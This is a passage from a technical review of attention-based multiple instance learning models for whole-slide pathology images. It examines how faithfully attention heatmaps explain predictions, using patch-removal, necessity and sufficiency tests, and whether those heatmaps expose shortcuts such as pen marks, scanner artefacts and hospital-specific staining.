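For ABMIL with a linear head, removing patches in order of their single-patch predictions, highest first, never raises the slide's score. By the deletion formula, removing a patch raises the score only if the patch's own score is below the slide's weighted average, and the highest-scoring remaining patch is never below that average. Removing patches in order of attention can raise the slide's score, as the fat in the example shows.

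### Why one study finds attention better than chance and the other does not

Attention ranks ahead of random in all eight columns of the 2024 results, while the 2026 results group the two together. The studies differ in several ways, three of which put attention at a disadvantage in the 2026 study.

To do well in two-sided removal when the bottom groups are removed first, a ranking has to put evidence against the prediction at the very bottom, below irrelevant tissue. Attention cannot do this because it puts irrelevant tissue at the bottom and contrary evidence somewhere higher. In the three-patch example, a random order averages 0.60 in either direction. Attention does slightly better than random when the top is removed first (0.57, where lower is better) and no better when the bottom is removed first (0.60, where higher is better).

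Testing only correctly classified slides also favors attention, because the evidence the model weighted heavily on these slides mostly supports the class whose probability the test records. Misclassified slides are rare on CAMELYON16 but common for TP53, where the 2026 models reached AUCs of only 0.62 to 0.71.

The types of task probably matter most. In regression and survival tasks, which make up 36 of the 60 settings, the output can be above or below a reference value. Suppose a model predicts how far a patient's score is above or below a clinical cutoff, and one region holds 80% of the attention on each of two slides. If that region scores +5 on one slide and −5 on the other, and the rest of the tissue scores 0, the predictions are +4 and −4, even though the region has the same share of attention on both slides.

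Removing the region first takes both outputs to 0, while removing the rest first takes the outputs to +5 and −5. With the empty slide counted as 0, the area between the curves is +1.67 for the first slide and −1.67 for the second. Attention's average area is therefore zero, the same as for a random ranking, although attention identified the deciding region on both slides. Ranking patches by a signed score would give +1.67 on both slides.

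The example heatmaps in the 2026 study fit this explanation. For an ABMIL model predicting HRD, the attention map generally highlighted the same structures as the more faithful maps, but it did not distinguish tissue that raised the prediction from tissue that lowered it.

The encoders and training runs also differed between the studies, and neither study changed one factor at a time, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. The evidence favours attention over chance when a metastasis-detection model classifies a slide correctly, but not for regression or survival. Relevance propagation orders the patches better than attention in nearly every setting the two studies tested.

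### Whether the reduced slides are realistic

Patch flipping assumes that the model's output on a slide with missing patches is evidence of how it treats the full slide. The same assumption can fail with ordinary images, where researchers often black out a region and the model may respond to the black square instead of the missing content.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared two ways of removing patches from the input to a classifier of breast MRI scans. When they painted regions black, the six methods they compared scored between 0.346 and 0.358 and a random ranking scored 0.355, so the test barely distinguished the methods from a random ranking. When they instead excluded the patches from the transformer's calculation, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the best methods scored 0.336, where lower is better.

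Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that MIL avoids the problem because a MIL model accepts bags of any size, so one can leave patches out without adding artificial filler to the slide.

The models seem largely able to tolerate a change in the number of patches. Both studies trained on samples of 2,048 patches per slide and tested on complete slides, which averaged about 10,000 patches in the 2024 data, so the models already handled a fivefold change in size. An average slide does not shrink below the training size until about 80% of its patches are removed. The random rows in the 2024 table also test the effect of size, because removing patches at random shrinks the slide as fast as removing them in any other order. In those rows, the probability of the correct class still averaged at least 0.94 in seven of the eight columns.

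*Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026) includes a similar control on CAMELYON16. Removing the 10% of patches with the highest learned scores cut the slide AUC from 0.973 to 0.835, while removing the same number at random cut it only to 0.961. The learned scores are not plain ABMIL attention, but the random removal again shows that a smaller bag does little harm by itself.

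The reply does not address the mix of tissue. A random sample of a slide's patches resembles the slide, but a slide without its top-ranked 30% may resemble nothing in the training data. The seriousness of this problem depends on the task. Removing the metastasis from a lymph node leaves normal lymph node, which appears in hundreds of negative training slides. Removing the tumour from a head and neck cancer slide leaves muscle, fat and connective tissue. HPV-positive and HPV-negative slides both contain tumour, so the model has never been trained on a slide without it. Its output could change greatly for reasons unrelated to how it processed the full slide, and whichever ranking removed the tumour soonest would score best on the test.

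Patch flipping is therefore most trustworthy for metastasis detection, where attention does comparatively well, and less trustworthy for the molecular tasks, where attention often does badly. The poor results on the molecular tasks are thus weaker evidence against attention, but they still count because other rankings do much better on the same test.

Predictions on very small bags can also be misleading. On the misclassified HPV slide described earlier, Hense and colleagues found that TransMIL scored the whole slide close to 0 but each patch on its own between 0.95 and 0.97. They saw this on various slides. TransMIL therefore does not treat a one-patch bag as a small slide. This is evidence against using single-patch prediction for TransMIL, and against the general claim that bags of any size are safe to use.

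Retraining the model on reduced slides would make such slides familiar to it. Poolpol and colleagues describe an earlier image benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that used retraining, in which several explanation methods did little better than random. But a retrained model may use different evidence from the original, so its results may not show which patches the original model used. An easier precaution is to train the original model partly on slides with whole tissue types missing, so that it has already seen slides like those in the test.

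### One percent is a lot of tissue

On a slide with 10,000 patches, each group holds 100 patches, so a micrometastasis of 20 patches can disappear in the first step. The score is then the same whether the heatmap ranked those patches 1st to 20th or 81st to 100th, although the difference would matter a great deal to a pathologist looking at the hottest spots.

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) removes patches in steps that start very small and grow, because the decisive evidence may occupy less than 0.01% of a high-resolution image. On whole slides, it removes only the top-ranked 0.1% to 10% of tissue patches and averages the tumour probability over that range.

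The full-range area also gives the order of patches in the middle and at the bottom of the ranking as much influence as the order at the top, although people rarely look at those parts of a heatmap. In the MRI study, the best method over the whole range was not the best over the first 30%. A good area also does not show whether the top patches are necessary or sufficient for the prediction. *GCE-MIL* treats necessity and sufficiency as separate criteria.

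### How much of the gap is the missing sign

Relevance propagation and single-patch prediction score patches for the same class or output whose score the test records. ABMIL's attention weights do not, so they do not indicate whether a patch raises or lowers that score. Some of their deficit may come from this rather than from highlighting the wrong tissue.

Poolpol and colleagues tried to separate the two causes. Their classifier sorts scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and they averaged the class-specific maps over these three classes to remove the class information. This worsened the score of Grad-CAM, one of the two best methods, from 0.336 to 0.475 (lower is better, and random removal scored 0.512). The last layer's attention weights scored 0.407, better than the averaged Grad-CAM map and about as good as the best averaged method (0.403). The classifier was right on only 57%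 of test scans, and averaging is a crude way to remove class information. Still, in this case most of attention's disadvantage came from its lack of class information.

The digit-bag results are consistent with this. Attention's low score on the 4-Bags task came almost entirely from the opposing digits. Chraki and colleagues found that when only the supporting digits counted, ABMIL's attention scored 86.8 out of 100, close to the 87.9 for single-image prediction.

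But a sign alone does not make a score faithful. In the 2026 benchmark, both simple gradient methods ended up in the same group as attention, although the gradient multiplied by the input has a sign and the squared gradient does not.

Attention weights have no sign, which makes the comparison uneven but is also a real defect for anyone using the heatmap. The weights may still identify the tissue that matters without showing whether it counts for or against the prediction, and the benchmarks don't rule this out. A direct test would rank patches by the absolute size of their contribution and compare that order with the attention order, but neither pathology benchmark does this.

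For ABMIL with a linear head, there is little reason to rank patches by raw weight, since multiplying the weight by the patch's own score takes almost no extra computation. Some models are built so that a removal test measures this product. *Interpretable and Interactive Deep Multiple Instance Learning for Dental Caries Classification* (2021) describes one for dental X-rays, whose weights do not have to add up to one. As long as the other patches' total weight stays below a fixed minimum, removing a patch lowers the output by its weight times its own prediction, divided by that minimum. The paper shows the weights and the local predictions as two separate heatmaps, so a reader can see how much weight each patch received and what the model predicted for it.

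## Whether the highlighted patches are necessary or sufficient for the prediction

Patch flipping evaluates a whole ranking of patches, but a pathologist looking at a heatmap is more likely to wonder whether the model would have made the same prediction without the red patches.

*GCE-MIL* separates two properties that such a set can have. Let $f(X)$ be the model's output on slide $X$, let $X_S$ be the slide reduced to the patches in set $S$, and let $X_{\neg S}$ be the slide without them. For a tolerance $\delta$ that the tester chooses,

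$$S \text{ is sufficient if } |f(X_S) - f(X)| \le \delta, \qquad S \text{ is necessary if } |f(X_{\neg S}) - f(X)| \ge \delta$$

The paper allows different tolerances for necessity and sufficiency. If the two tolerances are equal, and ignoring exact ties, a set of patches is necessary exactly when the rest of the slide is not sufficient.

Highlighted patches can be necessary for a prediction without being sufficient, and vice versa. If a model needs two kinds of tissue together, as in the AND rule on the artificial bags, each kind is necessary but not sufficient on its own. If a slide contains the same evidence twice, either copy is sufficient, so neither is necessary. The whole slide is always sufficient, so a sufficient set is only informative if it is small.

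### A slide with two metastases

Suppose a lymph-node slide has two metastases of equal size, A and B, and the model is an ABMIL with a linear head and no bias. Each metastasis gets 40% of the attention and would score +5 on its own. The normal tissue gets the other 20% and would score −2 on its own.

| Tissue on the slide | Score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3.60 | 0.97 |
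| Everything except A | 2.67 | 0.94 |
| Everything except B | 2.67 | 0.94 |
| Only A | 5.00 | 0.99 |
| Only B | 5.00 | 0.99 |
| Normal tissue only | −2.00 | 0.12 |

Removing either metastasis alone leaves the prediction positive, but removing both turns it negative. Each metastasis is therefore sufficient for the positive prediction, and neither is necessary. The prediction cannot be attributed to just one of them. Each contributes +2.0, although removing either one alone barely changes the prediction.

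A heatmap can make a lesion look unimportant even when that lesion is enough by itself for a positive prediction. Training could just as well have put 70% of the attention on A and 10% on B, with each region's own score unchanged. The slide's score would still be 3.60, but only A would look responsible. If someone then removes A, softmax redistributes its weight over the remaining tissue, and B's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.33. The slide's score falls to 0.33, which is a probability of 0.58, so the prediction is still positive.

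On a tumour-free slide, almost any handful of normal patches is sufficient for a "negative" prediction and no small set is necessary, because the patches are nearly all redundant.

### Keeping or removing the top patches

*GCE-MIL* tests necessity and sufficiency for nine MIL models on nine datasets. Four are classification tasks scored by Macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over the classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The other five are survival tasks scored by C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks correctly by risk. The table gives the average change from the full-slide score when the model receives only the selected patches, or all the patches except those.

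| How the patches were selected | Only these patches | All other patches |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Gradient saliency | −0.063 | −0.042 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.056 | −0.048 |
| Occlusion | −0.050 | −0.052 |

Keeping only the high-attention patches lowered performance by 0.078, less than half the drop from keeping only random patches. Removing the high-attention patches lowered it by 0.033, while removing random patches did not lower it at all. The weights pick out patches that matter, but those patches alone are not enough for full performance, and the models keep most of their performance without them.

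It seems only partly fair for the paper to count the small effect of removal as a failure of attention. If a slide contains redundant evidence, removing a small set of patches will have little effect, however the patches are ranked. Occlusion, which scores patches by how the output changes without them, did only slightly better than attention. The paper's own selection method reached a loss of 0.176, but it trains the model together with the selector, so that figure does not show that the original models had a necessary set of patches that attention missed.

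The size of attention's effect is uncertain. Both metrics compare predictions with the true labels, so the score hardly changes if removing patches makes some correct predictions wrong and as many wrong ones correct. The paper also gives a second figure, 0.107, for the average loss after removing the high-attention patches. It calls this figure "complement degradation" but defines it the same way as the 0.033, so the definitions don't explain the difference. Attention does worse than occlusion on both figures.

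### Several sufficient sets on one slide

*GCE-MIL* also measured redundancy directly, using an ABMIL model on the validation slides of BRACS, the breast dataset with seven categories. A set of patches counted as sufficient if it preserved the predicted class and lowered that class's probability by no more than 0.05. The table gives the share of slides with at least two sufficient sets that had no patch in common.

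| Patches per set | Search for sufficient sets | Highest attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72.67% | 70.89% | 0.38% |
| 16 | 51.07% | 59.89% | 1.34% |
| 32 | 29.00% | 22.70% | 2.86% |

With eight patches per set, nearly three quarters of the slides had at least two separate sufficient sets, and half had three or more. Selecting patches by attention found two such sets almost as often as the search did, but random selection almost never did. The weights therefore carry a lot of information about which patches can support the prediction. With 16 patches per set, attention did better than the search, so the search misses some sets and the true redundancy is higher than the search column shows.

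Pairs of larger sets were harder to find, probably because each set uses up more of the decisive patches. Removing the first set of eight patches that the search found lowered the output by only 0.08 on average, and removing the first three sets together lowered it by only 0.06, although the second average may cover fewer slides.

Two sets of eight patches may come from the same lesion. A carcinoma that fills 500 patches could supply 62 separate sets, and a pathologist would still count it as one lesion. The BRACS counts show that patches are redundant, but they don't measure how often separate lesions are redundant with each other.

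Small metastases cover far fewer patches than large ones, so a subset of a slide's patches may contain no tumour. *BagShift* (Yuan, Zhang et al., 2026) trained attention models on full CAMELYON16 slides, then gave them only 128 patches from each test slide, taken either at random from the whole slide or from a single neighbourhood. On the 27 slides with micrometastases, the random selections still contained tumour in 52.6% of cases and the neighbourhoods in 10.0%. The models classified 63.7% of these slides as positive with all the patches, 29.9% with the random selections and 7.3% with the neighbourhoods.

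In one example, 12 of a slide's 1,026 patches touched tumour. A random selection of patches with only one tumour patch gave the same probability of metastasis as the full slide, 0.73, but a neighbourhood without tumour gave 0.28. One tumour patch was therefore enough for the prediction here, and at least one was probably necessary.

In lung cancer subtyping, by contrast, using only 128 neighbouring patches lowered AUC by about half a point out of 100 for a model that had also trained on reduced slides. If almost any neighbourhood is sufficient, none is necessary, and it makes little sense to look for the one region behind a prediction. Yuan and colleagues caution against comparing this task too closely with CAMELYON16, because they had capped the lung slides at 512 patches. The 128 patches were a quarter of a capped lung slide but only about 2.5% of a typical CAMELYON16 slide.

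### Whether the tumour itself is necessary or sufficient

A high attention weight on tumour does not show whether the model needs the tumour to make its prediction. Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* with HIPPO, a method that removes patches from a slide or adds patches from another slide, then reruns the same model. They used pathologists' outlines to choose which patches to remove.

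They trained ABMIL models for metastasis detection on CAMELYON16 with six encoders. The test set had 49 slides with metastases and 80 without. For each encoder, they used whichever of five training runs was most accurate on the test set, which slightly inflates the original results. The chosen UNI model classified every test slide correctly, while the five UNI runs averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.98.

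The table shows balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy on positive slides and on negative slides) and the results of four tests. For the last two columns, the team inserted into normal slides either all the tumour patches from a positive slide or one particular tumour patch.

| Encoder | Accuracy on original slides | Negative after tumour removal | Positive on tumour alone | Positive with a whole tumour inserted | Positive with one tumour patch inserted |
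|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 1.00 | 73% | 98% | 98% | 59% |
| Virchow2 | 0.96 | 92% | 96% | 92% | 70% |
| Phikon | 0.96 | 86% | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| REMEDIS | 0.95 | 77% (large metastases) | 92% | 86% | 100% |
| CTransPath | 0.89 | 92% | 96% | 90% | 65% |
| RetCCL | 0.77 | 88% | 82% | 63% | 100% |

The UNI model made no mistakes on the original test set, but with every tumour patch removed, it still classified 13 of the 49 slides as positive. The tumour was therefore not necessary for the prediction on those 13 slides. Nine of them had contained macrometastases, and the model was right on only 59% of all the slides that had contained macrometastases.

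The other encoders did better on this test, but part of their advantage may come from tumours they had already missed. A model that misses a tumour on the original slide will usually still classify the slide as negative after the tumour is removed, and the test counts that as a success. RetCCL's 88% includes such slides, whereas the UNI model had correctly classified 49 positive slides before the removal. A fairer comparison would use only the slides that each model had classified correctly beforehand.

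Tumour alone was nearly always sufficient. The UNI model failed on one slide, where it missed a micrometastasis that it had detected with the surrounding tissue present. Removing the normal tissue helped the models with the other five encoders detect micrometastases that they had missed on the full slides, and the RetCCL model detected twice as many. Normal tissue can count against a positive prediction, as it does in the example with two metastases, and a small tumour may not outweigh it.

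The single inserted patch came from one macrometastasis, and results with it are a poor guide to how the models respond to other tumour patches. The UNI model missed this patch, a square 128 µm wide, on 33 of the 80 normal slides. But when Kaczmarzyk and colleagues inserted randomly chosen tumour patches in growing numbers, the UNI model was the most sensitive of the six. The RetCCL model, which had detected the single patch every time, was the least sensitive. Sensitivity levelled off for most models at around 16 patches.

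They also looked for the largest amount of tumour that a model could miss. They removed the tumour from a slide, then kept adding back whichever tumour patch raised the predicted probability least. In some cases they could add 1.5 mm² of tumour, or about 90 patches, before the prediction turned positive. Most of these weak patches looked much like the ones that were sufficient on their own, though some contained fat cells as well as tumour. A pathologist therefore can't reliably tell from a patch's appearance whether it would be enough to produce a positive prediction.

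### Tissue around the tumour

On the 13 slides that stayed positive, the UNI model must have used something outside the outlines. To find out how far away it was, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues removed the tumour and a margin of surrounding tissue. The table gives the share of slides that the model then correctly classified as negative.

| Margin removed | All 49 slides | 22 slides with macrometastases |
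|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 59% |
| 64 µm | 78% | 68% |
| 128 µm | 80% | 73% |
| 256 µm | 86% | 82% |
| 1,024 µm | 88% | 86% |

Most of the improvement came within the first 256 µm, about two patch widths, and mainly on the slides with macrometastases. Margins made little difference to the models with other encoders.

The team then ran the reverse test, adding a band of tissue (a halo) from around each tumour to the 80 normal slides and averaging the predictions for each halo. When the halo was 1,024 µm wide and started at the tumour outline, the average prediction was positive for 10 of the 49 halos with the UNI model and 5 with the Phikon model. When it started 256 µm outside the outline, the numbers were 7 and 5. A strip 64 µm wide at that distance was enough in 5 cases for UNI and 3 for Phikon. Surrounding tissue was therefore sufficient for a positive prediction in a minority of cases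 with both models, although the margin test had shown little sign that Phikon used it.

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues give two possible explanations. A metastasis may change the tissue around it, and the model may have learned to recognise that change. Or the model may have learned an unreliable boundary between slides with and without metastases. The first explanation fits the way the effect faded with distance and was strongest around large tumours. It fits less well with the six slides that stayed positive after the removal of a full millimetre, three of which had contained only micrometastases. A property of the whole slide, such as its staining, could explain those six results.

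The outlines may also have missed some tumour cells at the edges. The UNI model was the most sensitive to small amounts of randomly chosen tumour, so it would be the most likely to react to any that remained. But missed cells at the edges would not easily explain the halos that began 256 µm away.

If the first explanation is right and the model recognises a reaction to the tumour, whether its prediction is an error depends on what the prediction is for. A section cut just beside a metastasis might show the reaction without any tumour cells. A positive prediction would then be wrong about the slide but right about the patient, and it could be a good reason to cut another section. However, a pathologist who looked at the highlighted tissue would find no cancer and could not confirm the diagnosis.

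The cue becomes dangerous if the same reaction occurs without cancer, for example in an inflamed lymph node. The UNI model showed no sign of this problem on CAMELYON16, where it made no false positive predictions on the 80 normal slides. However, those slides come from only two hospitals and may include few nodes with a similar reaction. A collection of inflamed but cancer-free nodes would be a much better test than more slides with the tumour cut out.

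A model could also depend on patches that have little to do with either the tumour or its surroundings. Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, identified 28 CAMELYON16 slides where CLAM's usual tissue detection had failed to exclude scanner marks. Their test for such slides removes every patch that a quality-control network classifies as more than half empty background, then runs the same CLAM model again. If the probability of tumour falls, the removed patches had supported the positive prediction. Because the test selects patches by their estimated background, it cannot show that the scanner marks themselves are responsible for any fall. If a model did need such patches and gave them high attention, the heatmap would correctly highlight patches the model used, but a reader might mistake mostly bare glass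 for tumour.

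## What attention shows when the model has learned a shortcut

A model that depends on patches of mostly bare glass may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but isn't a sign of the disease. Testing the model on more slides from the same hospitals won't expose the shortcut, because it predicts the label on those slides too. An attention heatmap seems able to expose it. If the model relies on ink on the slide, for example, we would expect the heatmap to show high attention there.

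### Ink, blur, stain and hospital

Pathologists often write on glass slides. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues found pen marks on an average of 11.6% of the TCGA slides they screened, from 0.9% in ovarian cancer to 32.8% in prostate cancer. The figure was 18.1% at five German institutes. Some marks outlined tissue, and others gave the tumour's size or the number of lymph nodes with and without tumour. Pathologists often use ink to point out cancer cells, so a model may learn only that ink means cancer, as *SliDL* warns, and such a model is useless on unmarked slides.

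Defects can also differ between classes by accident. In the training data for *Foundation artificial intelligence models enable high-accuracy diagnostic differentiation of hybrid neurofibroma/schwannoma*, a study of nerve sheath tumours, pen marks remained on the hybrid tumour slides. The schwannoma samples were smaller, so a larger share of their patches contained background and staircase-shaped artefacts. A model could have used these defects to help separate the two classes.

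Staining and scanning vary between laboratories, so a slide's appearance can reveal which hospital it came from. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained image networks to recognise the hospital behind TCGA slides of six cancer types. The average AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Standardising the colours lowered the AUC, but it stayed above 0.85 with every method they tried.

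The hospital becomes a shortcut when the label also varies between hospitals, as genetic ancestry does because hospitals serve different populations. When slides from the same hospitals appeared in both the training and the test data, a network predicted the ancestry of breast cancer patients with an AUC of 0.798. When Howard and colleagues split the data so that no hospital was in both, the AUC fell to 0.507, about the same as guessing, so the network had been relying almost entirely on signs of the hospital. Across the six cancers, networks could predict 56 clinical, genetic and demographic features with the usual split, but 20 of these were no longer detectable when the hospitals were kept separate. Accuracy fell much less for tumour grade and most other features with a clear basis in the tissue.

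These were ordinary image networks without attention heatmaps, but attention models face the same risk. *HERO* (2026) points out that if an encoder stores information about the hospital, scanner or stain, every model built on that encoder inherits it. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten pathology encoders and found that they varied widely in robustness to such differences.

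### A slide with its attention on the background

On at least one CAMELYON16 slide, high attention on background did point to a possible shortcut. Parreño Centeno and colleagues ran their background-removal test on the slide tumor_008, using CLAM models that received 4,000 patches per slide. Patches estimated to be more than half background made up 19.5% of the total but received 94.9% of the attention and supplied 96.4% of the total absolute contribution to the score. Removing them cut the average tumour probability of three models from 0.959 to 0.153, and all three predictions changed from positive to negative.

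A heatmap of this slide would show a reader the patches behind the prediction. But the test still can't show that the scanner mark was responsible, since a patch that is 60% background could have tumour in the other 40%. Removing only the patches on the scanner mark would better isolate the mark's effect.

Tumor_008 is also an extreme case. Parreño Centeno and colleagues ran the same test on 27 slides with scanner marks, and this slide had the largest average change in probability. On 23 of the 27, removing the background patches did not change any of the three models' predictions.

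### A cue planted on positive slides

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting a shortcut themselves. In *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024) altered patches only on the CAMELYON16 slides with metastases. They added the words "Clever Hans", blurred the patch, or drew a red line like a pen mark. In one series they altered every slide with metastases and varied the share of altered patches. In another they varied the share of altered slides and changed about half the patches on each altered slide.

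ABMIL models trained and tested on these slides generally became more accurate as the amount of alteration increased, so they were using the alteration as a cue. The gain was usually smaller when only some of the positive slides had this cue.

To judge the heatmaps, Albuquerque and colleagues ran each model on the test slides with and without the alteration and kept only the slides where the alteration changed the predicted class. A heatmap passed if altered patches were more common among the 20% of patches with the highest attention than on the slide as a whole. The share that passed rose with the amount of alteration, which suggests that attention moved towards the altered patches.

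Keeping only the slides whose prediction flipped makes sense, because the alteration certainly mattered there, but it also favours attention. If a model already classifies a slide as positive because of its tumour, adding ink doesn't change the class, so the slide is excluded from the score even if the model now relies mostly on the ink. The remaining slides are probably mainly ones with metastases that the model misses without the cue. There can't be many, since the official test set has only 49 positive slides.

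The pass mark is also low. On a slide with 1,000 patches, half of them altered, a random ranking would put about 100 altered patches in the top 200 (20%), and the heatmap passes with 101. A random ranking would therefore pass on nearly half of such slides, although Albuquerque and colleagues describe values close to 0 as what one would see without the alteration. Someone looking at a heatmap with 101 altered and 99 unaltered patches in red would have little reason to suspect the ink. If every patch is altered, no heatmap can pass, because altered patches make up 100% of both the top group and the slide.

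Albuquerque and colleagues also measured the correlation between a slide's attention weights before and after the alteration. It fell as the alteration increased and was notably low for blur. A low correlation shows that the weights changed, but not that they moved to the altered patches. The researchers suspect that the weights of blurred patches vary more because those patches contain so little usable information.

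### A cue planted on negative slides

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added a cue to the slides without metastases to simulate a pathologist marking them with a blue pen. They encoded one blue patch with UNI and added 36 copies of its vector, enough to cover a square 768 µm wide, to each of these slides. An ABMIL model trained on these slides reached a balanced accuracy of 1.0 on the test set.

The shortcut model's attention highlighted the metastases on the positive slides. But removing every tumour patch did not change its predictions, whereas the same test had turned most of an ordinary UNI model's positive predictions negative.

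The team then searched the positive slide test_002 for the patches whose removal lowered the tumour probability most. In the model with the shortcut, no patch lowered it by more than 0.02, and the small effects were spread evenly over the slide. In a model trained on the original slides, the largest effect was 0.09, and the patches with large effects lay inside the tumour outline. The median effect was about 0.00005 in the model with the shortcut and 0.00000005 in the other model, where a few patches accounted for nearly all of the effect. Five more positive slides gave similar results.

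| | Albuquerque and colleagues | Kaczmarzyk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Slides with the cue | Positive | Negative |
| Cue | Text, blur or a red line on existing patches | 36 added blue patches |
| Encoder | ResNet50 pretrained on pathology | UNI |
| Attention on positive slides | Moved towards the altered patches | Highlighted the metastases |
| Intervention | Adding the cue flipped the prediction on the slides they scored | Removing the tumour changed no predictions |

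Kaczmarzyk and colleagues conclude that their model used the lack of a blue square as its cue for metastasis. This may explain why attention pointed to the shortcut in one experiment and to the tumour in the other, although neither study tested the explanation. A patch containing a red line on a positive slide can receive weight, but no patch contains a missing blue square. As with the missing decoy in Raff and Holt's artificial bags, the weight goes to something else that may have no effect on the prediction.

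A model with a linear head could implement this shortcut with a bias of +3, a score of 0 for every tissue patch, including tumour, and a score of −8 for every blue patch. On a normal slide, the blue patches get 90% of the attention, so the slide's score is 3 − 7.2 = −4.2 and the probability of metastasis is 0.01. A positive slide has no blue patches, so its score is +3 and the probability is 0.95 however the model divides its attention. The tumour could get 80% of the attention or none, and removing it would not change the prediction.

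In this example, once the model has learned the shortcut, lowering the training loss no longer requires changing the attention weights on positive slides. The tumour might keep a high weight from early in training, before the model depended on the square, or the attention network might give it one because its vectors are unusual. The experiment does not show which happened.

The unchanged predictions also do not prove that the tumour had no effect on the model's score. If removing the tumour lowers the score from 10 to 5, the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993. A model that had learned both the tumour and the missing square could therefore look like one that had learned only the square. Removing the blue squares from the normal slides would distinguish the two, because a model that relied only on the square would then classify those slides as positive.

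The square would probably have been easy to spot on the heatmap of a normal slide, where it was present and the prediction depended on it. A reader who checks only the positive slides, where people tend to look for disease, would miss it. The two experiments also differ in encoder and in the amount and type of alteration, so the best test of the explanation would be to repeat the blue-square experiment with the squares on the positive slides.

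### The fat on slide test_066

Attention was more useful in explaining a missed metastasis. The model that Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained with the CTransPath encoder wrongly classified slide test_066 as negative. On the heatmap, attention was strongest in the fat and fairly weak in the tumour, so they suspected that the fat was causing the error.

Pathologists checked an outline of the fat, and the team removed the patches that overlapped it while keeping every tumour patch. The model then correctly classified the slide as positive, and its attention concentrated on the tumour. The fat was therefore necessary for the wrong prediction.

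This leaves two possible explanations. The model may have treated fat as evidence against metastasis, or the fat may have been neutral but diluted the tumour's signal by taking up most of the attention weight. The heatmap can't distinguish between these explanations because attention weights have no sign. Comparing the fat's score with the tumour's would help.

To test whether the same fat could cause errors elsewhere, the team added it to the other 48 positive slides. This changed correct positive predictions to negative on two slides with the UNI model, two with REMEDIS, one with Phikon, one with CTransPath and five with RetCCL. Fat from test_066 can therefore cause several models to miss a metastasis, but it rarely does, even with CTransPath, which had missed the original slide. These errors may be limited to slides where the tumour's signal is already weak.

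The heatmap was useful for choosing which tissue to remove. On its own, it could not show whether the fat had influenced the error or how rarely the fat would matter on other slides.

### Shortcuts that do not stand out on the slide

A heatmap is most likely to reveal a shortcut when the cue is in particular patches of the displayed slide and away from the diseased tissue, as ink in the margin, a blurred corner or a scanner mark can be. A missing cue or a staining difference across the whole slide doesn't meet these conditions.

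Suppose that one hospital's stain adds the same vector $\mathbf{d}$ to every patch vector. Because the attention weights sum to one, the slide vector becomes

$$\sum_k a_k(\mathbf{h}_k + \mathbf{d}) = \sum_k a_k\mathbf{h}_k + \mathbf{d}$$

If a stain shifts every patch's feature vector by $\mathbf{d}$, a linear head with weights $\mathbf{c}$ adds $\mathbf{c}^\top\mathbf{d}$ to the score, wherever the attention falls. If this adds 2, a slide that would have scored −1 scores +1, and its probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73. The heatmap may still be centred on the tumour. Removing patches doesn't expose the stain either, because each remaining patch carries the same shift. Real stains don't change every patch equally and can also alter the attention weights, but a heatmap can't localise an effect that is spread over the whole slide.

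Training and testing on slides from different hospitals, as Howard and colleagues did, is a better test for this kind of shortcut than recolouring a slide and running the model again. Recolouring is only a partial test because their networks could still identify the hospital after the colours had been standardised. Accuracy can also fall at new hospitals when the model has not learned a shortcut, because a real link between tissue and label may exist in one hospital's patients but not in another's.

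*SCALE* (2026) points out that attention maps mainly show where the evidence is concentrated, not which features drive the prediction. Heatmaps therefore also miss shortcuts in the same patches as the disease, such as a pen stroke across the tumour.

A pixel-level heatmap may be enough to reveal a shortcut based on a visible mark inside a patch. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) planted an artefact in the images of one class and used relevance propagation to trace the classifier's output back to single pixels. The heatmaps exposed the artefact on a single image, even when it was very small. The classifier learned from labelled patches and had no attention pooling, so this is evidence for pixel-level relevance, not for attention.

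Naming the features in a patch can also help. In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) trained a network to represent each patch vector as a short list of active "concepts". A pathologist then interpreted each concept from the patches that activated it most. Their model, ProtoMIL, still uses attention pooling, but its linear head gives a signed contribution for every concept. On the PANDA prostate slides, three of the ten concepts with the largest average contributions corresponded to out-of-focus areas and tissue borders, which held no diagnostic information.

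Sun and colleagues set these and other artefact concepts to zero and retrained the model. Accuracy on PANDA stayed at 0.916 and the AUC fell only from 0.970 to 0.964, so the model had used the shortcuts but did not need them. The method can find only shortcuts that the concepts capture. For example, the concepts were robust to differences in staining. This should make ProtoMIL less likely to learn a stain shortcut, but it also means the concepts could not reveal one in an ordinary ABMIL model that uses the original patch vectors.

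Naming the features is not enough to expose a shortcut that is itself a real feature of the tumour. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues found strong dependencies between molecular markers and other tumour properties in the data used to train such models. A model meant to predict one marker can therefore learn the signs of another, or of a high tumour grade. According to the University of Warwick, the models predicted some markers with just over 80% accuracy, compared with about 75% from tumour grade alone.

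If a model relies on a shortcut such as tumour grade, a pathologist checking its heatmap could find high-grade tumour in the high-attention regions and reasonably approve it. The problem appears only when the model is tested on cases of the same grade. When Dawood and colleagues tested models within a single subgroup, such as high-grade breast cancers, accuracy fell substantially.

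## Predictions of mutation, infection and survival, where no lesion defines the answer

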